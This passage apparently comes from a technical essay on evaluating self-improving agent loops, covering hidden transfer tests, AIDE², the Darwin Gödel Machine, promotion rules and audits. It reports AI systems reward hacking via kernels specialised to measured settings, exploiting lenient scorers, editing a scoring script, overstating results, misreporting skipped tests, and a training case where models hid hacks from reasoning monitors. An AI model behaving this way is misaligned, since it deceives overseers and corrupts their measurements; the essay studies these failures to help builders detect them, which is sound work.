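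An average can hide a loss even among the measured settings, as another grade D kernel shows. Opus 4.7's kernel for a physics simulation scored 1.13 times the original overall but was about 4% slower on both of the larger grids. It must have been nearly 1.6 times as fast on the smallest grid, which was enough for promotion. A builder can catch such a loss by checking each setting separately.

The 30% includes two benign cases, where nothing was wrong with the kernels but memory speed already limited both the old and new ones on the hidden setting. The four grade C cases count as successes, although they passed with help from the instructions. Counting the benign cases as successes and the grade C cases as problems gives 18 problem cases out of 53, or 34%.

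Claude Fable 5 assigned the grades, citing specific code or measurements for each, and a second model regraded 21 of the kernels without seeing those grades. The two models gave the same grade to 15 of the 21 and agreed on whether the case was benign for 18. Two of the disagreements were over grade D kernels that ran a few percent slower on the hidden setting, a slowdown the second model attributed to noise.

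### Removing the hidden setting from the instructions

The grade C cases arose because the instructions for three cryptographic tasks accidentally named the hidden setting. To test the effect, Gallego ran new searches on these tasks with all three models, once with the original instructions and once with the hidden setting removed from them. Four of the nine final kernels had a branch for the hidden setting with the original instructions, and all four branches disappeared with the edited ones.

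It is less clear whether the leak helped kernels pass the transfer test. Seven of nine passed with the original instructions and eight of nine with the edited ones. In two tasks, a general kernel did well on the hidden setting, so the special branch was unnecessary.

The third task, from the Kyber encryption standard, used arithmetic modulo 3,329 in the measured settings and modulo 8,380,417 in the hidden one. GPT-5.5's speed-up in the hidden setting fell from 2.31 to 0.68 when the instructions no longer mentioned the hidden modulus. Gallego takes this as evidence that the leak had concealed a failure to generalise. But the other two models failed with the original instructions and passed with the edited ones. There was only one search per condition, so the differences could easily come from random variation in what each model wrote.

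### Designing a hidden test

The hidden setting must not appear in anything the proposer reads, including task descriptions and documentation, and it should be hard to guess. In one task, Gallego removed the hidden width from the instructions, but GPT-5.5 still wrote a branch for it because a published standard uses that width. It also tuned the other widths, and the gain transferred. Standard encryption schemes also use a short public list of numbers, so a kernel can include a branch for each one.

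The builder of a hidden test has far more sizes to choose from, but this helps only if the builder avoids obvious ones. In two physics simulations, GPT-5.5 had written special code for grids whose widths were powers of two. The hidden tests revealed this because they used widths of 192 and 1,536, which are not powers of two. A comparable test for a coding agent might use private repositories with unfamiliar layouts and build tools instead of more tasks from the benchmark's repositories.

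The test has to measure performance as well as correctness. All nine grade A kernels gave correct output on the hidden setting, but eight were slower than the original there. Searching the code for branches on parameter values is an easy extra check, but it would have missed both the oversized tables and the wrong constant.

Recording the cause of each failure helps the builder decide what to do next. A wrong constant in a kernel needs correcting, a benign failure calls for a hidden setting with room for improvement, and a leak invalidates the test. The builder should also run the transfer test sparingly, because a hidden setting that guides repeated searches is no longer held out.

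### Why a wide range of settings defeats fingerprinting

Gallego also proved that fingerprinting by exact value stops working when there are enough possible values. If the builder draws settings at random and no value has a probability above μ, a program with special code for L values has at most an Lμ chance of recognising a hidden setting. With 40 branches and 100,000 equally likely sizes, that chance is 0.04%.

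The same idea limits overfitting when a loop reuses N randomly drawn settings for many rounds. A fingerprinting program gains by doing well on values that happen to occur more often in the sample than in the population. If P(b) is the probability of value b and n_b is the number of times it occurs among the N settings, the typical excess is small:

E|n_b − N × P(b)| ≤ √(N × P(b)) ≤ √(Nμ)

Let the program's score vary by at most σ on either side of a reference score. It treats all values without a branch alike, so a value with a branch can differ from the rest by at most 2σ. Adding up the L branches and dividing by N gives

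average inflation ≤ 2σL√(μ/N)

The limit is 0.8 points for 250 settings, 40 branches, 100,000 equally likely sizes and the largest possible σ (half the score range). The one-bit attack in the previous section gained about 11 points from 250 tasks when it could sort them into 40 equally common types.

The proof covers only programs that recognise individual values. A program can also branch on a range, such as all sizes above 500, and a few ranges can cover every possible size. In Gallego's simulation with 25,600 sizes, an attack that grouped sizes into ranges was about 47 times as effective as one that used single values. The proof doesn't cover grade D failures either, since those kernels never check which setting they are running on. Detecting those failures requires hidden data with different statistics, like the uneven buckets.

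### How far the kernel results go

All the searches used one type of chip, an Apple M1 Pro, and each model searched each task once. Even if the 53 searches were independent, the 30% failure rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 44%. Timing noise was below 1% on three of the four tasks that Gallego checked, but about 10% on the fourth, so a 5% gain there could be noise.

Gallego repeated three of the Opus 4.7 searches. In one, where the gain had transferred before, it transferred again, with a speed-up of 17.6 times on both measured and hidden settings. The sumcheck search again produced a kernel that was fast on the measured settings (5.3 times) but slow on the hidden one (0.89 times). This time the kernel had no branch for d = 2. Instead, the model had sped up arithmetic in the measured number system and left the other unchanged. In the third search, the one with the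 overgrown tables, no new kernel beat the original. These repeats suggest that some tasks allow several kinds of specialisation, so blocking one shortcut may only lead to another.

### A loop whose gains did transfer

The gain transferred without a leak in 33 of Gallego's 53 successful searches. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* tested transfer more broadly with AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent.

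AIDE² consists of two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent receives some code and a metric, and keeps editing the code until it has spent a fixed amount of money. It sees a public score for each attempt and finally submits one solution. AIDE² scores that solution on private data, and the agent's grade is the average private score over all tasks:

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ private score of agent a's chosen solution on task t

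The tasks cover machine learning, optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and the improvement of agent harnesses. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the current research agent. The loop keeps the rewrite if it gets a higher grade than the current agent. Because the budget is fixed, a version can't win just by using more resources.

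This design uses one score to guide the research agent and another to decide promotion. About a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE² graded and rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so a loop that selected on public scores might have accepted many of them. Some may have been real improvements that were wrongly rejected because of unlucky private scores. The rewriting agent also sees the private grades, so the private data isn't strictly held out.

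Over eight days, AIDE² made 99 proposals and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, or about 0.011 per accepted change. The paper treats differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, so some of the seven gains may have been partly or wholly luck. One accepted version also repaired a private scoring script that had crashed whenever a single test case failed. The repair was sensible, but it means the agent's code could affect its own grading, and part of the rise may come from fewer crashes.

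The stronger evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used in the run. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench machine-learning research problems. In the fourth test, the agent has to improve the core of a physics-based weather model. The comparison includes a human-designed agent developed over two years. A standard error follows each figure.

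| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| After proposal 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Final, from proposal 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-designed | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beats the starting agent on all four benchmarks, which is good evidence of a real improvement. The last two promotions, after proposal 47, made a clear difference only on ALE-Bench. The final agent is far ahead of the human-designed agent on ALE-Bench and about level with it on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. The ALE-Bench lead is less impressive because the human-designed agent did no better there than the starting agent, which was a stripped-down version of an older system.

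Only the weather forecasting test is outside the kinds of task used for selection, and it has just one task, run three times per agent. Both evolved agents found the same family of changes to the weather model in all three runs. The starting agent and the human-designed agent each found a comparable solution at most once. This consistency suggests a real advantage on this problem, but one task can't show how the agents would do in other sciences.

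All the authors work at Weco AI, which sells research agents and uses the human-designed agent in production. The outside tests covered only agents from the eight-day run, the most productive of three. The other two runs accepted four and two rewrites.

### Another model inside the same agent

A harness evolved with one language model may contain fixes for mistakes that other models don't make. Zhang and colleagues tested this in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments by putting different models into the starting agent and the best evolved agent.

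| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, used in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench results support Sakana AI's claim that the changes are general improvements in agent design, but the Polyglot results don't. On Polyglot, the gain was 16.5 points with o3-mini but little more than 1 point with either Claude model. The Claude models started much higher, so the evolved agent may mostly have corrected problems specific to o3-mini.

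A test can also change the model and the tasks together. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8% without further changes to the harness. The gain was 8.0 points on the search tasks and 3.4 points on held-out tasks. The improvement carried over to another model, but part of it may have been specific to the search tasks. That part is hard to estimate because the search tasks made up only about a tenth of the total.

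The final AIDE² agent evolved with Gemini 3 Flash, but it also outperformed its starting version with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, except with Fable 5 on MLE-Bench, where the difference was within one standard error. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash in the evolved agent scored 1858, while the more expensive Fable 5 in the starting agent scored 1796 on the same budget. Part of the advantage came from fixing a basic fault in the starting agent, which put its whole history into each prompt. 48 of its ALE-Bench runs stopped early because the prompt no longer fit. The evolved agent used short summaries instead, which made prompts about 50 times smaller on this benchmark.

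### Other languages, benchmarks and domains

Zhang and colleagues also tested the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents on benchmarks other than the ones they evolved on. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent, and a difference that small on 200 tasks could be due to chance.

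In another run, the search used only Polyglot's Python tasks. The resulting agent did about as well in other languages, including C++ and Rust, as one evolved on all the languages. It also clearly beat both the starting agent and Aider, a coding agent designed by people. The gains therefore probably didn't depend on Python, but all the tasks came from one benchmark and shared a format.

Hyperagents tested transfer to a less similar task. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them grade solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. The transferred agents initially scored 0.0, so their skill at the old tasks did not help directly. The researchers then froze each agent's procedure for proposing changes and used it to generate new grading agents for 50 rounds. They measured the rise in test score from the starting agent to the best new one.

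| What the experimenters transferred | Median gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| The part that solves tasks | 0.100 |
| The part that proposes changes | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the part that proposes changes. It had acquired a persistent memory and a way of tracking results, both useful in any domain. The size of the gain is harder to interpret because, as in paper review, the starting score of 0.0 reflected a wrong answer format, so some of the 0.630 came from learning the right one. The transferred procedure was clearly better at getting a broken agent to work, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, came from improving the agent's judgement.

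The advantage was much smaller in longer runs where the procedure could keep changing. After 200 rounds, agents that began with the transferred version reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, which was not a statistically significant difference. AIDE² had a similar result when an evolved research agent did the rewriting in the outer loop. Across three runs each, the evolved agent reached an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-designed agent, so its skill at research tasks did not clearly make it better at improving agents.

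Transfer is easiest to show when the starting agent is weak, because basic repairs help almost everywhere. *TransHarness* (2026) cites a benchmark in which an evolved version of a simple harness still trailed OpenCode, a mature coding harness, with the same model and tasks. A builder with a mature agent should therefore test whether the evolved changes improve that agent too. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test by combining a transferred improvement procedure with ProofAutoGrader, an existing system for grading olympiad solutions. After 200 rounds, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. This gain of 0.040 is much smaller than 0.630, but it can't come from repairing an agent that scored zero.

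## Scoring capability, integrity and cost separately

A capability gain can hold up on every transfer test and still not be worth keeping. An agent may solve more new tasks because it makes several attempts at each one, or because it skips slow tests and reports that they passed. A capability score records only the extra solved tasks. A builder who cares about honesty and cost has to measure them too, then decide how to combine the measures, or axes, into one promotion decision.

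### Five candidates and one combined score

Suppose the coding agent's tasks fall into two families, bug fixes and new features. The team also measures the average cost per task and the share of runs in which the agent's report matches the log of what it did. It combines everything into one score:

score = 0.4 × bug fixes + 0.4 × new features + 0.2 × honest reports − 2 × cost in dollars

The results below are invented and, for simplicity, free of noise.

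| Version | Bug fixes passed | New features passed | Honest reports | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 60% | 60% | 95% | $1.00 | 65.0 |
| Skips tests | 70% | 70% | 83% | $1.00 | 70.6 |
| Bug specialist | 78% | 50% | 95% | $1.00 | 68.2 |
| Extra attempts | 66% | 66% | 95% | $2.00 | 67.8 |
| Small trade-offs | 68% | 58% | 92% | $1.20 | 66.4 |
| Clean gain | 62% | 61% | 95% | $1.00 | 66.2 |

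All five candidates score higher than the incumbent. The candidate that skips tests scores highest, although its reports are false more than three times as often. The only candidate that is no worse than the incumbent on any axis scores lowest of the five.

With these weights, one extra point in both task families offsets a loss of 4 points of honesty or an extra 40 cents of cost. A candidate that gained 10 points in both families could lose 40 points of honesty and keep the same total score. To keep the test-skipping candidate from beating the incumbent, the team would have to raise the weight on honesty from 0.2 to more than 0.67. Even then, a large enough gain in capability could make up for a loss of honesty.

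### Four rules for the same candidates

The team could instead set a threshold for every axis, say at least 55% in each task family, at least 90% honest reports and a cost of at most $1.50. A stricter rule would reject any candidate that does worse than the incumbent on any axis. A fourth option is Pareto selection, which keeps every version that no other version dominates. One version dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one.

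| Rule | Candidates that pass | New incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | All five | Skips tests |
| Minimum on every axis, then highest score | Small trade-offs, clean gain | Small trade-offs |
| No regression on any axis | Clean gain | Clean gain |
| Pareto selection | All five | None, since the loop keeps a pool |

Minimums rule out the three worst trade-offs, but they let the loop use up any margin above them. The new incumbent has already lost 3 of the 5 points of honesty that the minimum allows, and a later candidate can lose the other 2. Minimums suit qualities with a natural limit, such as a fixed budget.

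The no-regression rule prevents this drift if the measurements are exact, but it also rejects trades that the team might want, such as a large gain in capability for a few extra cents. When scores are noisy, it can also reject good candidates by accident. For example, a strict no-regression rule applied to the outside benchmarks in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* would have kept the agent from proposal 47 and rejected the final agent, because the final agent scored lower on MLE-Bench and the weather task by amounts within the noise.

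Pareto selection avoids choosing weights, but someone eventually has to choose which version to deploy. The pool contains the test-skipping candidate, which can become a parent of later versions. The pool also grows quickly with the number of axes. If 80 candidates had random, unrelated scores, about 5 of them would be undominated on two axes and about 25 on four.

### When a formula ranks candidates wrongly

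*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent whose scoring formulas went wrong in several ways. One loop searches for solutions to problems in fields such as quantum information and chip design, and another edits the searching agents' prompts, tools and notes. A fixed program, which the agents can't edit, does the scoring.

One task was to find a small circuit that prepares a particular quantum state. The score, which the loop tried to lower, was the number of two-qubit gates plus 0.1 times the circuit's depth, or number of successive steps. The best published circuits had 44 gates and depth 8, or 45 gates and depth 7. The system found one with 44 gates and depth 6. It matches or beats both published circuits on each measure, so it is an improvement whatever the weights. But a circuit with 43 gates and depth 15 would have scored better still, and many users might consider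 that circuit worse.

In a search for quantum codes, larger codes were better, and a residual measured how far a proposed code was from being valid. The scoring formula gave partial credit for any residual below 1, so an unconfirmed code of size 25 with a residual of 0.072 outscored a confirmed code of size 24. Ganesan fixed this by giving credit only for residuals below 0.01. Validity should be a condition for receiving a score, because a weighted sum lets a candidate make up for being invalid by doing well on other measures.

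A scoring formula can also reward worse solutions. In one run, an agent set up the task of finding a network that sorts 31 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, and wrote the scoring range backwards. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. Automatic checks had confirmed that the test accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but not that better networks scored higher. The search found no valid network with 179 comparisons, so the error did no harm. A builder can catch such errors by scoring a few solutions of known quality and checking that the better ones score higher.

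### Two real acceptance rules

Zhang and colleagues used a no-regression rule to improve Veritas, the system described earlier that writes test programs. In each of the first 11 rounds, a model proposed an edit to Veritas, and the loop measured how well the resulting tests agreed with official verdicts on up to four benchmarks. It kept the edit if mean agreement rose, no benchmark got worse and a set of regression checks passed. The loop accepted two edits. One was an instruction to make each check as loose as possible while still rejecting wrong solutions.

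The rule required no significance test or repeat run, so chance may have affected the results. If an edit has no effect, and each of four benchmarks is equally likely to rise or fall, all four rise one time in 16. Over 11 rounds of such edits, the chance of at least one false promotion is about 51%. The rule can also block real improvements. An edit that helps on every benchmark, but shows a gain on each only 80% of the time, passes all four 41% of the time. These figures assume the benchmarks are independent and ignore the regression checks.

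Zhang and colleagues later changed the rule so that, in rounds 12 to 25, the loop could adopt an edit for a single benchmark if its gain there exceeded the noise and a second run reproduced it. The loop accepted two edits this way. Results on unrelated benchmarks no longer block an edit under this rule, but the system needs a different version for each kind of task. In the last seven rounds, an edit also had to pass a statistical test on each benchmark where it was to apply, and the loop accepted none. The record doesn't show whether the rejected edits were worthless or their gains were too small to detect.

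The Infinity Machine's gate sets a separate limit on cost. A candidate's score may fall by at most 0.03 on the development tasks and by at most 0.03 on a held-out set, and the candidate may cost at most 1.5 times as much as the incumbent. A person reviews any gain above 0.3, which is sensible when shortcuts tend to produce larger gains than real improvements.

The gate made one decision on a real edit, which consisted of four pieces of advice the system had written after studying 16 of its own runs. One was to test an idea for 60 seconds before committing the budget to it.

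| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Development tasks | 0.927 | 0.944 |
| Held-out tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relative cost | 1.00 | 2.02 |

The advice led the agent to run more experiments, which doubled its spending. The gate rejected the candidate on cost alone. Ganesan notes that the gain of 0.017 came from a single run and is within the noise. The held-out result could not show an improvement either, because the incumbent already had a perfect score.

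Both of the gate's limits are relative to the incumbent, so regressions can accumulate across edits. Two successive edits that each multiplied the cost by 1.42 would pass, although together they would double it. Ten edits that each lost 0.03 would also pass, and together they would lower the score by 0.3. Limits relative to the original version, or a fixed budget like the one in AIDE², would prevent this drift.

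### An axis that only observes

An axis can either affect promotion or only inform the builder. An axis that only informs the builder is useful because the loop doesn't select for changes that artificially improve it. For example, AIDE²'s reward-hacking rate was measured using GPU kernels that played no part in selection.

Each agent tried to make kernels faster in an isolated speed test. The researchers then inserted the kernels into programs that train a language model or one of two image models, for a total of 38 kernel-program pairs. They counted a pair as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation, but either lost more than half of that speed-up during training or crashed. They averaged speeds over three runs.

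The rates given earlier (55%, 39% and 32% for the evolving agent, and 39% for the human-designed one) correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 of the 38 cases. The final agent hacked in nine fewer cases than the starting agent. If their results are treated as independent samples, the rates differ by 24 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 45 points. But all the agents faced the same cases, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often their results differed. If the final agent avoided nine of the starting agent's hacks and added none, a difference this large would arise by chance only 0.4% of the time. If it avoided 21 and added 12, that probability would be about 16%. The same kernel can also appear in more than one training program, in which case the 38 cases contain less information than 38 independent ones.

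The three-case gap in hacking between the final evolved agent and the human-designed one is almost no evidence of a real difference. The 95% interval runs from 14 percentage points more hacking by the evolved agent to 29 points less. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take roughly 570 independent cases per agent.

Under this definition, a kernel can count as a hack only if it is faster in isolation, so an agent that never speeds anything up has a hack rate of 0%. Interpreting a falling rate therefore requires knowing how many kernels got faster. The definition also doesn't distinguish accidental failures to transfer from deliberate exploitation of the speed test.

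A real decline in the hacking rate is still plausible, because selecting on private scores favours agents whose solutions work beyond the public test. The final agent's prompts also remind it to prefer robust solutions because it can't see the private data. If AIDE² had selected on the hacking rate itself, a fall would be harder to interpret, since the loop could have lowered the rate by producing fewer fast kernels.

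### When the observer becomes a target

A model's reports on its own work can be a good observing axis. Proposers in the Infinity Machine exploited lenient scoring in four incidents, and in two of them their reports mentioned the exploit before Ganesan found it in the scores. One task was to build the smallest neural network that adds ten-digit numbers. A proposer got the parameter count down to one in two and a half minutes by writing four of the weights as constants in the code, where the scorer didn't count them. When asked about review risks, the proposers disclosed the loophole.

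A loop that penalised such admissions might reduce admissions without reducing exploits. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case like this, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. The training run was small and not part of any production model.

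Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour apparently got worse. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning remained useful, but it was a much less reliable guide than before.

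In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, open discussion stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the decline, although two runs can't establish how large the effect usually is. The effect may also vary between models. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which could make them more prone to this effect.

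Google cited the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same caution applies to a loop that doesn't change the model's weights. If the promotion rule counts admitted shortcuts against a candidate, an edit that tells the agent to keep its reports brief could win promotion by reducing the admissions. When Ganesan learned of an exploit, the remedy was to repair the scorer, which removed the reward for the exploit without penalising its disclosure.

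Honesty can still affect promotion if the builder measures it with evidence the agent doesn't write. A separate process can log tool calls and rerun tests, and a canary case can reveal copied answers. The cost figure should come from the provider's bill, not the agent's estimate. The builder can keep the agent's written reasoning, and perhaps a second set of honesty tests, out of the promotion rule. If the honesty score used for promotion keeps rising while results on the second set get worse, the loop is probably improving the score without making the agent more honest.

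### The cost of many gates

Every axis that can veto a candidate will sometimes veto a good one. If five independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of good candidates, the share they reject together is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

If ten independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of acceptable candidates, together they wrongly reject about 40%. The total is lower if the checks tend to fail on the same candidates. To keep the total at 5% with five independent checks, each can wrongly reject only about 1%, which requires testing on more tasks or tolerating larger losses.

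Splitting one task set into several axes makes this worse. Suppose the team with 250 tasks divides them into five families of 50 and rejects any candidate whose measured score drops in any family. The measured gain in each family has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. A candidate that is truly 1 point better in every family would fail about 86% of the time.

The team could tolerate small drops instead. For each family's check to wrongly reject only 5% of harmless candidates, the team would have to allow a measured drop of about 7 points. A candidate that had really lost 5 points in one family would then pass that family's check about 70% of the time.

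Another option is to retest failed candidates on fresh tasks. If a check rejects a candidate only after two failures, its false-rejection rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the combined rate for five checks falls to about 1.2%. However, harmful candidates also get a second chance, so a loss that one test detects 80% of the time would cause a rejection only 64% of the time.

Adding a deterministic check doesn't increase the number of edits rejected through bad luck, because the check gives the same result every time. Before running any benchmark, Zhang and colleagues automatically rejected edits that named a particular task or benchmark, exceeded a size limit, or changed files outside a permitted list. Such checks can be too strict, but they take almost no compute.

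A team with only a few hundred tasks should therefore decide promotions using one pooled capability score, exact checks and a firm cost limit. It can record the score for each task family without letting that score block a promotion. Every few promotions, it can compare the incumbent with the original version on a larger set of tasks from each family. This comparison can detect losses too small to notice in any single round, and it can use more tasks because only two versions have to run.

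## Checking a reported gain after the run

After a run ends, a reviewer can still find out what the gain consists of, but can't change which candidates the loop promoted. If the team in the 250-task example hands over its final coding agent with the claimed 15-point gain, the reviewer should ask for every promoted version, the scoring code, the logs and the compute bill.

The team will probably also send a written account of what improved, but this is weak evidence, and the model that did the work often wrote it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new training method. Epoch AI compared the results with those of SDPO, a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol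 achieved 15% of SDPO's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results.

This comparison covered only one human method, so it doesn't show how often models exaggerate. But even an honest proposer would tend to overstate a gain if it knew only the selection scores. The write-up is still worth checking for signs of exploits, since the proposers in the Infinity Machine described some of their own.

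### Running both versions again

The easiest check is to rerun the original and final versions several times each on the same tasks. The apparent gains in the Terminal-Bench loops that Zeng and colleagues studied disappeared under this check.

The original version needs rerunning as much as the final one does. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, GPT-5.4 mini with an unchanged harness scored 59.4% in one comparison and 56.9% in another, even though each score was an average of two runs. The evolved harnesses in those comparisons gained 1.9 and 0.5 points, both less than the 2.5-point difference between the baselines.

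Both versions also need the same time limits. Zeng and colleagues scored one set of 16,000 finished runs under two limits. The average success rate was 39.7% with Terminal-Bench's original limits and 49.2% with two hours per task. On one task, the rate rose from 4.8% to 41.4%. If the team took the original agent's score from an old run with shorter limits than the new version had, much of the 15-point gain could come from the extra time.

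### The same compute without the evolution

The team's 80 candidates gave the loop 80 attempts at each task. To claim that the loop solved more of these tasks, the team should compare it with the unchanged agent, given 80 attempts at each task and the same feedback.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* makes this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models and five attempts per task. In one condition, the methods had no access to the tasks' tests. In the other, they were given each attempt's pass/fail result and could keep any attempt that passed. The table gives average percentages of tasks solved.

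| Method | Without tests | With tests | With tests, at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | |
| Original harness, five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Original harness, solution revised four times | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolved across all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness revised for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

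In every column, trying each task five times did better than evolving a shared harness. A reviewer has to run this baseline because its score can't be predicted from the single-attempt score. If every task had the same 67.6% chance of success, five independent attempts would solve 99.6% of them. The five attempts solved only 82.0%, because some tasks are much harder than others.

Comparing harness evolution with the baseline only on the search tasks overlooks that a harness can be reused. The loop runs the search once, while the baseline needs five attempts at every new task, and the 82.0% depends on tests that a user with a new problem may not have. But counting reuse as a benefit changes the claim from solving these tasks to building a better agent. The right test of that claim is to give each version one attempt at new tasks, at the same cost per task. On Terminal-Bench, the evolved harnesses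 had no average advantage in that comparison either.

An agent that rewrites its own harness can outperform the equal-compute baseline. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, each method had 2,000 actions. With Claude Opus 4.8, an agent that could rewrite its memory, skills and tools during play scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 for one with a fixed harness. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. The agents wrote useful tools, such as one that compared successive frames. On five longer strategy and simulation games, the advantage was smaller, at 6.4 points for Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4. These experiments adapted the harness to each game separately, so they show that rewriting a harness can be a good use of compute within a task, but they don't show that the rewritten harness would help on other tasks.

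*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) recommends a related control for checking whether a gain comes from self-evolution. The control run keeps the same budget and removes only the self-evolving part of the loop.

### Whether the proposer deserves the credit

A team may also credit its gain to a strong proposer. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, tested this by varying the model that writes the updates and the model that uses them independently. For an agent model f and a proposer e, the gain is

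Δ(f, e) = score of f with the harness that e produced − score of f with the original harness

A proposer's rating was the average gain across three agent models, and an agent model's rating was its largest gain with any of three proposers. The tests covered software engineering, tool use and tasks that require specialised skills. Each task was scored before the proposer saw the agent's attempt at it, so no update could contain lessons from the task it was being tested on.

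Changing the proposer made little difference. The best and worst of seven proposers were at most 3.1 points apart on any benchmark, and Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, produced the largest gain on the skills benchmark. In one task, Qwen3.5-9B and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote skills with the same sequence of steps, and either skill raised an Opus 4.6 agent's score from 0.67 to 1.0.

The agent model mattered more. On SWE-bench Verified, the mid-range Qwen3-235B gained up to 19.3 points, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the stronger Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Opus had less room to improve, and Qwen3-32B loaded the skills only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models.

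The small differences between proposers don't prove that they are equally good. Qwen3-235B was the best proposer on SWE-bench Verified and the worst on the tool-use benchmark, a reversal that noise could also produce. Taking the largest of three gains also favours lucky results, although luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 15 points. A reviewer can still use two checks from this study. They can have a cheap model write the updates and see whether the gain remains. They can also search the logs for tasks where the agent never opened the new skill, because the skill can't have caused an improvement there.

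### One sentence that reproduces the gain

An evolved prompt may contain dozens of instructions, only one of which matters. Zeng and colleagues audited large reported gains, looking for that one instruction. They covered twelve benchmarks and three models: GPT-5.4 nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of the prompts and skills came from the public releases of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, a simpler version of SkillOpt, and the rest came from the researchers' own runs.

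For each benchmark, a language model read the evolved text and flagged instructions that might explain the gain. The researchers checked these by hand, wrote the most likely one as a short rule, and added it to the original prompt. They finalized the rule before scoring it. Across 27 model-benchmark pairs with a reported gain above 3 points, this one addition recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

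On SpreadsheetBench, the rule required the model to write computed values, not formulas, into the answer cells. The released grader didn't recalculate formulas, so it treated every formula cell as empty. The rule raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 33.5 to 62.5, while full evolution reached 64.6.

In each LiveMathematicianBench question, the task is to choose the strongest of five statements that can be proved. Some questions include an option saying that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. That option was the right answer in all 85 questions that contained it, so a model could answer them correctly by always choosing it, without reading the mathematics.

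This rule recovered at most 51% of the gain, because the models often ignored it. GPT-5.4 nano chose the option on only 4% of the questions where it was correct, compared with 67% with the evolved skill. The skill gave a reason for choosing the option, made it the default, listed its possible wordings and repeated the instruction just before the final answer. The loop had found both the shortcut and a way of stating it that the model would follow. So a gain can still come from a shortcut even when a short rule stating that shortcut fails to reproduce it.

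Matching a gain with one short rule doesn't prove that the gain came from cheating. PUPA tests whether a model keeps private details out of requests to an outside service. A rule to replace those details with general descriptions matched the full gain, and Zeng and colleagues found no flaw in the test. On HoVer, where a system must find several related Wikipedia articles, one rule recovered less than half the gain for two of the models, whose improvement apparently came from several search strategies.

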